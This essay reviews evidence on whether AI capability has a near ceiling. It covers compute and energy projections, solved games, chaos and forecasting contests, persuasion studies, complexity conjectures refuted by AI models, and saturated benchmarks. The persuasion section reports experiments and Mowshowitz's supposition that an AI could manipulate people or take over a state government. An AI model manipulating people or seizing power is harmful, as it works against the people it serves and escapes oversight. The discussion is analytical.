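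Transistors may stop shrinking earlier than that. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fitted a model to 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the progress in speed. The model assumes that transistors cannot get smaller than about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the scale of a silicon atom, and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. It predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The model leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions and the specialised circuits that perform much of AI's computation, so it is better evidence about when miniaturisation will end than about when AI chips will stop improving.

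Far larger training runs are physically possible even without a new kind of chip. Ho and colleagues imagine one that lasts a year and uses as much energy as the world did in 2021. On CMOS chips at the estimated limit of energy efficiency, it would perform about 10³⁵ operations, roughly ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training run. Developers would run short of power stations and chips long before reaching that scale.

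### Power, chips and data up to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run four different constraints would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays during training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

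The delays arise because some training steps have to wait for others to finish, however many chips are available. Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached.

The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected hardware to become four times as efficient, lower precision to double that, and training to last three times as long. The run would therefore need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

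Newer figures have raised the expected demand. Ostrovsky finds that a frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant generates about 7. Developers would probably link several data centres by fibre-optic cable. In 2024 Epoch projected that all US AI data centres would have roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, but they could demand 100 on the trend Ostrovsky reports. All US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with chips and companies can build gas turbines quickly.

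Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, also found no compelling reason for the growth in compute to stop before 2030. It projected training runs 1,000 times the size of the largest at the time. Chip supply has since become a stronger reason for doubt. The new AI computing capacity that goes on sale each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with about sixfold in 2023. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025.

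The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's, partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would become about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production, and spending on AI hardware and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch does not expect progress to stop at that point, because chips will keep improving and companies can train new models with the compute they already have.

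Training data may run short sooner. Nesov expects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 and one of 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, a year after Epoch's date for a run of that size. He estimates that the ideal amount of training data would be about 4.5 times what developers will have for the 2028 model, and 15 times what they will have for the 2031 model. Developers can repeat data or generate more with AI, but Nesov is unsure how much the shortage would still reduce the benefit of extra compute. These are one forum author's estimates, and they assume that developers keep using present methods.

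A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's, an increase of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Better software would add to this. Still, detailed projections cover only a small part of Forethought's 23 orders of magnitude.

### Why more compute need not mean much more capability

No agreed rule converts effective compute into capability. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same score as an old one. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude therefore means the old method would need a trillion times as much compute to match the new one. But if the old method levels off below the new one's score, no amount of compute would be enough, and the gain can't be measured this way. A trillionfold increase in effective compute can also leave the score almost unchanged.

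Benchmark indices do not supply the missing rule. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the model behind Epoch's capability index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so they are three units apart. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that this distance comes from the choice of curve, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well. So the index cannot establish how much capability ten times as much compute would add.

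*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models the gain in capability as roughly C^α × D^β × η^γ, where C here stands for compute, D for data and η for the efficiency of algorithms. The exponents α, β and γ determine how much each input matters, and they can be found only by measurement. As a simplified example, if the gain depended on effective compute alone, increasing that compute by 23 orders of magnitude would multiply the gain by about 200 with an exponent of 0.1, but by only about 1.7 with an exponent of 0.01.

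The exponent also need not stay the same over so wide a range. AI capability could level off after three more orders of magnitude of compute, even if physics allows twenty. *AI in 2030* projects compute in detail but leaves open how much more scaling general intelligence would take, and whether scaling would be enough without new algorithms.

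## Tasks on which greater intelligence may gain little

Physics permits far more computation than today's machines perform, but a more capable system can do better at a task only if the task leaves room for improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two reasons a task may leave little room to outperform people. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

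These tasks bear on the third premise of the argument about open models, that today's models would look inadequate beside a far better system. If an open model already does a task about as well as anything could, no later system will make it look inadequate at that task. However, it is hard to tell which tasks are like this.

### Games that nobody can play better

In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so a computer can check every possible game in moments. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. Most adults soon learn to play without mistakes, and a superintelligence could not beat them when they do.

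Checkers (draughts) is far larger, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved it in 2007, after computations that began in 1989. They proved that perfect play by both sides again leads to a draw, and their program Chinook plays well enough never to lose. The best human players had come close to this level without a proof. Marion Tinsley, for decades the strongest player in the world, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995.

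Even in a solved game, a program that never loses can improve a little, because it may beat fallible opponents more often if it gets better at setting traps.

For most work nobody has a proof like Schaeffer's, so people have to guess how close to perfect they are, and they can guess badly. Chess players couldn't measure how much better than the best grandmasters it was possible to play until programs started to beat them. An accountant can be sure that a correct sum can't be improved, but can't know how much better their advice on a merger could have been.

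### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every T days, and that the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size. Then

useful forecast time = T × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

If forecasters measured the initial state a thousand times more accurately, their errors would take only about ten more doublings to reach the same size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If errors doubled every day and a half, that would extend the forecast by about 15 days. Another 15 days would require a further thousandfold improvement in measurement, or a millionfold in all.

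Some error is unavoidable when predicting a chaotic system. Instruments have finite precision, simulations introduce small numerical errors, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to about a metre after 33 doublings. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos limits how well some things can be predicted, however intelligent the forecaster is.

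Weather is the standard example. In 2023 Heninger and Johnson wrote that atmospheric simulations became useless after about 10 days, when they did worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. AI has since improved on the simulations of that time. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, learned from decades of weather records and produces a range of possible forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. It beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures of accuracy. A better method can evidently get more out of the same observations. But if errors keep doubling, each extra day of forecast still requires the initial error to shrink by the same factor.

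Much about chaotic systems can still be predicted. It is easy to estimate the number of wet days in a typical London July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system even when they cannot predict any single event, and that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably.

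Intelligence has uses besides prediction. Someone steering a canoe down rapids can't predict the water a minute ahead but can correct course every second. A system that observes often and reacts quickly can control some processes that it could never forecast, so being unable to predict far ahead need not severely limit what it can achieve.

### Forecasting world events

Elections and wars are harder to classify than the weather, because nobody has equations for them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams with simple software to help them. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that both tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people are already near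 the limit.

The best test so far comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results since 2024.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
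|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines. The news agency AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

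Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but the bots would also be tied with people if they had just caught up and were about to overtake them. The next few seasons should help show which explanation is right. If the bots move into a clear lead, people were not at the ceiling. If new models keep improving at other work while their forecasts remain only as good as people's, a shared ceiling becomes more likely.

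The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and then only one point by the summer. The scores are too noisy to show whether this is the start of a plateau. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring season runs from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. A lead of less than about four points would be hard to detect in a contest of that size.

AI forecasters could also plateau at human level because they mostly repeat what people think, even if much greater accuracy is possible. *Not So Fast*, a sceptical reply from Good Judgment, a company that employs elite human forecasters, objects that an AI system anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. Contests on questions with no market and no published human forecast would show whether bots are copying people in this way.

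It would also help to know how much the best forecasters differ. If they had reached a ceiling, they would give nearly the same probabilities, only luck would separate their scores, and pooling their forecasts would add little. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, compared with nine in the previous season. If the same four finish on top again, they are probably more skilled than their colleagues, which would mean that it was possible to forecast better than the average professional.

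Betting offers a harder test, because a market price combines the judgement of many people who have money at stake. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company whose founder says its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Steady profits across many bots would be strong evidence that it is possible to forecast better than humans do. A few spectacular successes are weaker evidence, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to publicise their results.

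All these results concern the near future. Metaculus chose the spring contest's 297 scored questions from events that would be settled between January and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, on a benchmark that compares the two. Good Judgment disputes this and reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. If small differences in world events grow as they do in the weather, the best possible forecasts for ten years ahead may be much less accurate than the best possible forecasts for next month. People and machines would then perform equally well at long range because neither would have the information needed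 to do better.

### Persuasion

Researchers cannot ethically try to talk people into harming themselves, so most experiments on persuasion measure changes of opinion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against another person or against GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. However, the human debaters were ordinary members of the public, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people.

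*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, though the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The extra training helped so much that the models cannot have been at a ceiling before it. The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment pitted a model against professional campaigners or tested whether people would act against their own interests.

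Mowshowitz expects AI to become far more persuasive than any person. An AI system that merely combined the skills of many good persuaders, thought faster than they do and noticed every small reaction in the listener would be more persuasive than any of them. Sceptics reply that persuasion depends on context, such as who is speaking and whether the listener trusts them. Mowshowitz answers that a capable system could arrange a favourable context, or tell a human speaker what to say through an earpiece.

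People disagree more sharply about what persuasion could achieve. Mowshowitz recounts an exchange about whether a "superpersuasive" AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years and for under $50 billion, using existing construction technology. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought it could not. Mowshowitz thinks it essentially could, but only by taking over at least the government of California. No experiment has come close to settling this.

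Chaos in the brain may give people some protection against manipulation by AI. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. An AI system that can't predict how someone will respond would find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term. It is not known whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. A persuader can also watch each response and adjust the next sentence, so unpredictability probably limits a planned campaign of manipulation more than it limits a conversation.

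### What no program can do

People easily mistake what they can't currently do for what is impossible. A post that Mowshowitz quotes uses turning lead into gold as its example of a feat that no amount of intelligence could accomplish. Physicists did it in 2025, though at a prohibitive cost. Mathematical proof is more reliable than intuition here because it can cover every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of.

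The halting problem is the best-known case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If a program that could do this existed, call it a checker, someone could write a second program that gives its own code to the checker and then does the opposite of the result. The second program would loop forever if the checker's output was "finishes" and stop if it was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

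Greater intelligence may still gain a lot despite the proof, because any imperfect checker can be improved, even though none will ever be complete. Suppose a checker is never wrong but sometimes answers "unsure", and a programmer writes a contrary program that stops whenever it gets that answer. The checker can't classify this program correctly, so it must answer "unsure", and the program stops. The programmer now knows one answer that the checker lacks and can add it.

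The limit is also less severe in practice than it sounds. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Even so, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that people have generally known how well-designed programs work. Neural networks are much harder to understand. For the most part, people can only observe which outputs a network produces for which inputs.

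### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many other supposed limits on computers are conjectures. The most famous one concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

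NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Tens of thousands of problems are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

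The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It consists of n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "Anna comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes". The task is to find out whether some combination of choices satisfies every condition. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so with 100 choices an exhaustive search could take about 10³⁰ steps.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of choices and c is a fixed number greater than zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra choices would double the minimum time. A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions with more than three options and implies that, as the conditions grow longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying every combination.

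Both hypotheses are false. An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input and 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Ten days later OpenAI announced its own refutation in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both came with proofs that a computer can check. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

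2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n)))

The O stands for an unknown constant multiplier. ETH required the exponent to stay above some fixed fraction of n. In the new algorithm's exponent, n is multiplied by log log n ÷ √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The table shows how slowly this factor shrinks, using base-2 logarithms and omitting the constant.

| Number of choices, n | log n | log log n ÷ √(log n) |
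|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶, or 65,536 | 16 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits | 256 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 |
| 2^131,072 | 131,072 | 17 ÷ 362 ≈ 0.05 |

The algorithm has no practical use as it stands. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own settings to calculate when it starts to differ from an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time does so only on problems with at least 2^131,071 choices and conditions, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

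The damage to theory was much greater, because researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems were hard. One example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. The standard method takes time proportional to the square of the texts' length, and researchers had proved that nobody could do substantially better unless SETH was false. ETH similarly supported the belief that nobody can find groups of mutual friends much faster than by exhaustive search. As Fortnow notes, these problems may still be as hard as everyone thought, but the arguments from ETH and SETH no longer support that belief.

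Two more conjectured limits were disproved in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, which a well-known algorithm solves in about n² steps. The other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, which previously took about n³ steps. Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gives algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) credits their discovery to Anthropic. For a list of a million numbers, the change from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 1% of the steps, and overhead could easily cancel that saving.

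Gasarch's article on 3SUM includes a draft from two years earlier that lists the reasons for believing the three conjectures. The first was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. Gasarch acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence, and the other reasons were little stronger. Repeated failure by clever people is a reasonable guide to what similar people will achieve next, but a poor one to what a more capable system can do, so a limit inferred from those failures may apply only to the people who have tried.

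Some conjectured limits may hold. Gasarch notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find, turned out to be true. The refutations of the 3SUM and shortest-route conjectures moved the supposed limits only slightly. Gasarch suggests replacing the refuted conjectures with weaker ones, such as that no algorithm for 3SUM takes substantially fewer than n^1.5 steps, and jokes that these will last until AI refutes them too.

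### Why P versus NP is still open

The refutation of ETH did not show that P equals NP, because the new algorithm is still far slower than any fixed power of n. Nor does the algorithm speed up every problem in NP. In theory one can translate any of them into 3-SAT, but the translation may need many more choices than the original problem. If a route through 100 cities became a formula with 10,000 choices, a modest saving on the formula would not make the route faster to find. Fortnow reports that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest such route, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

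Proving that P and NP differ would require showing that every possible fast algorithm fails, including ones nobody has invented. In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related result about a restricted kind of computation, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, is ad − bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly, but Anthropic proved that calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes more steps than any fixed power of the grid's size.

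This proves a limit that had been conjectured, but only for calculations of that type. Ordinary programs can do much more than add and multiply, and Fortnow sees nothing in the proof that would extend to them.

Fortnow believes that P and NP are different and does not expect to live to see a proof, whether from people or machines. A reader of the blog *Computational Complexity* objects that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved problems that once looked just as hopeless. Fortnow's own record gives the objection some support. In the blog's 2016 post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions such as SETH in the near future. That prediction held for ten years, until AI disproved one such assumption. Fortnow also admits to not imagining, as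 recently as 2022, that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would reveal little about how well AI can do on the problems people actually have. It would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some cases of each NP-complete problem. Programs already solve many practical cases of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, or come close to the best answer. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely meet a problem their computers can't solve unless they go looking for one.

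## Whether today's methods are near their limit

Physics permits far more computation than AI uses today, and few of the tasks people care about have a proven limit. Progress could still stop much earlier if current methods have a lower limit. Nearly all leading systems are large neural networks that developers pre-train and then improve with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If these methods are near their limit, today's open models may be close to the best anyone will have until someone invents a replacement.

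### Towers and balloons

In March 2025 Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, argued that no known law limits how capable a language model can become. Many people suspect that each AI method will go further than the last without ever reaching general intelligence, just as a hot-air balloon rises higher than a tower but can't reach the Moon. Carlini objected to this comparison because known physics explains why a balloon can't leave the atmosphere, and there is no known equivalent for language models. Sceptics rely instead on lists of things that language models supposedly can't do, and models have repeatedly gone on to do them.

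Carlini used to be a sceptic, and around 2021 thought it obvious that a program trained only to predict the next word would lose coherence after a few paragraphs and would never form an internal model of the world. Carlini now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down what a model would have to do to change their mind, because otherwise it is too easy to replace each failed prediction with a new one. If a sceptic listed tasks that they expected every model to fail but that people find trivial, Carlini guessed there was a 70% chance that models would solve them within a year or two.

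### Four supposed limits

Carlini proposed four limits that a sceptic might commit to, and noted that models had already partly passed three of them. The evidence since then is much stronger for some limits than for others.

One proposed limit was that language models can't learn from a small amount of data, so they could never pick up a new board game just by reading the rules. Carlini's counterexample was OpenAI's o3. It solved puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test Chollet designed, after seeing fewer than four examples of each, though at great expense. But o3 was learning from examples in its prompt, using abilities it already had. Carlini acknowledges that acquiring those abilities in training still takes many orders of magnitude more data than a person would need.

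Progress at games doesn't settle whether today's methods are near their limit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the strategy video game Slay the Spire was hard for even the best models to win in the spring of 2026. Six months later, the best models were winning more than nine games in ten at its base difficulty. Much of that improvement may have come from training newer models, so it doesn't show that any one model learned the game quickly.

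Models can also clearly surpass their training data on problems whose answers a computer can check. In chess, researchers trained language models on games between weak players, and the models played better than anyone in those games. One explanation is that weak players make different mistakes, so a model that has learned the most typical move avoids many of them. Reinforcement learning goes further because it doesn't need examples to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had produced right answers. An internal Claude model had no earlier refutation to copy when it found the algorithm with which Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

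The third proposal concerned the depth of reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do at once. It can reason further by writing out intermediate steps and building on them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take human programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them around three hours. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens in finding its faster algorithm for 3-SAT. When Carlini wrote, a model could take in only a few hundred thousand tokens at a time, but Carlini thought this limit was too high to matter much in practice.

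AI can evidently produce new knowledge in mathematics and computer security. Carlini thought that producing new knowledge might be the one barrier that language models would never cross. It is also the hardest barrier to define, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem. Mathematics offers the clearest test, since nobody can look up the proof of an open problem. Besides the results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. They also mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

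AI has had less success with new ideas about AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether frontier models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempts improved performance only 15% as much as that technique did, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

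These early results come from a single technique and compare the models with people who had already succeeded, although many human research ideas fail too. But the models could measure whether an idea worked, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain the result. Slow, compute-intensive feedback might explain it, since testing a training technique means training a model, whereas a computer can check a finished proof quickly.

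### The burden of proof

Today's methods may still have a limit, even though several supposed limits have turned out to be wrong. Carlini accepts that someone who claims they can build a magic box that does everything better than people has to show that it is possible, not just challenge others to prove it impossible. But improvement with scale has continued across six orders of magnitude, so someone who expects it to stop within the next three arguably has to explain why too. Carlini is not sure which side has the burden of proof.

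Carlini believes that something will eventually stop exponential growth in capability, but has no idea what. The only reason Carlini gives is that people who scale up a technology across many orders of magnitude usually meet problems they didn't foresee. They may still find a way around those problems. Nobody could have fitted a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but engineers invented the transistor and computers kept improving.

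Giving one side the burden of proof does not make its prediction less likely. A hospital that must choose between an open and a closed model still has to allow for both outcomes.

Carlini's main example of a plateau is the US space program, which was limited by funding rather than by a technical ceiling. When the United States founded NASA in 1958, it gave the agency 0.1% of the federal budget. That share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and by the end of the 1960s NASA had landed people on the Moon. An observer in the mid-1960s might reasonably have expected a lunar base. Instead, NASA's share halved within about five years and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

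Progress in language models has also depended on rapidly rising spending. By Carlini's figures, the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. A frontier run now costs about $500 million. If investors lost patience, progress could stall far below what the methods could achieve.

Carlini described early signs that AI progress would plateau or continue exponentially. Before a plateau, developers would release more models like GPT-4.5, which by Carlini's account was only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and funding might run out within a year or two. If progress stayed exponential, developers would soon use the outputs of one generation of models to train the next.

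By late 2026, the signs pointed to continued growth. Annual spending on AI hardware and data centres was approaching $1 trillion. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind helped generate training data for their successors. But Carlini was looking five years ahead, and less than two years have passed.

### The case for a nearby ceiling

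In *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025), the neurosurgeon Jeff Arle argues that intelligence has an asymptote, a level that it approaches more and more slowly without ever passing. He claims that AI benchmark scores are already approaching this level and that present systems are close to it.

Chess shows how the first claim can be true without the second. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Howey observes that chess programs overtook people, but that their improvement then slowed near an Elo rating of 3,500, while the best human players seem unable to get much beyond 3,000. Chess has a best possible way to play, so ratings may level off because the game leaves little room for improvement. Even so, by Howey's figures, the programs levelled off about 500 points above the best people, a lead that means about 18 wins for every loss, leaving out draws. Howey expects AI in general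 to hit a limit at some multiple of human ability, which would still leave a great deal of room above today's open models.

Better evidence for a nearby ceiling is the growing amount of compute that progress requires. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that each equal step in capability needs a fixed multiple of the effective compute used for the last one. Suppose the multiple is ten. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so AI would advance by one step a year. If spending then stopped growing, better hardware (a factor of 1.5 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 3) would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year. AI would advance by about 0.65 steps a year, roughly a third slower than before. The slowdown could be worse if researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms.

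Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies, one of which found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year and the other thirteenfold on average. However, these are prices for things AI can already do, and they can fall even while the next advance becomes more expensive.

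Nesov's projections for 2028 and 2031 suggest that training data may also run short. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome this fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own attempts, in simulations and in the real world. Carlini was less sure, and suggested that reinforcement learning might be a one-off trick, or the first of several that would be increasingly hard to find. Learning from attempts also requires some way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

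Rewarding a model for correct work is easy in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof. Rewarding it for choosing a promising research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. If models improve mainly where a computer can score them, they may become superb at programming while their judgement barely improves.

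Some recent tests are consistent with this. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of AI systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, which required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs.

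These results show that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but each result describes models at one point in time, so they do not show that judgement has stopped improving. If new models keep getting better at code while making no progress on METR's judgement tasks, the case for a ceiling will become much stronger. For now, a ceiling is a plausible explanation for the weakness.

### What a saturated benchmark shows

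A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Their scores then have to level off, whether or not the models have stopped improving. This is a serious problem for Arle's argument from benchmarks.

The formula behind Epoch's capability index shows how much improvement a saturated benchmark can hide. With α set to 1, a model whose capability is five units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3%, and a model ten units above it scores 99.995%. On a test of 100 questions, both would usually get 99 or 100 right, even though their capabilities differ by five units.

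Mistakes in a benchmark can make scores level off even earlier. If five of the 100 questions have the wrong official answer, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95. Flawed benchmarks are common. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks and judged three to be flawed. It verified one and lacked the information to judge the other four.

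METR has had trouble keeping its own tests hard enough. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Kinniment and colleagues described the same difficulty in November, calling capabilities increasingly hard to measure. METR could look for remaining weaknesses by requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50%, but it would then need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

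A test without a maximum score would be more informative. *SuperARC* is a test based on Kolmogorov complexity, and its difficulty can keep increasing. It measures how well a model finds patterns in data by having it compress the data and predict what comes next. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, leading language models were still far from human-level AGI and superintelligence, and often scored similarly.

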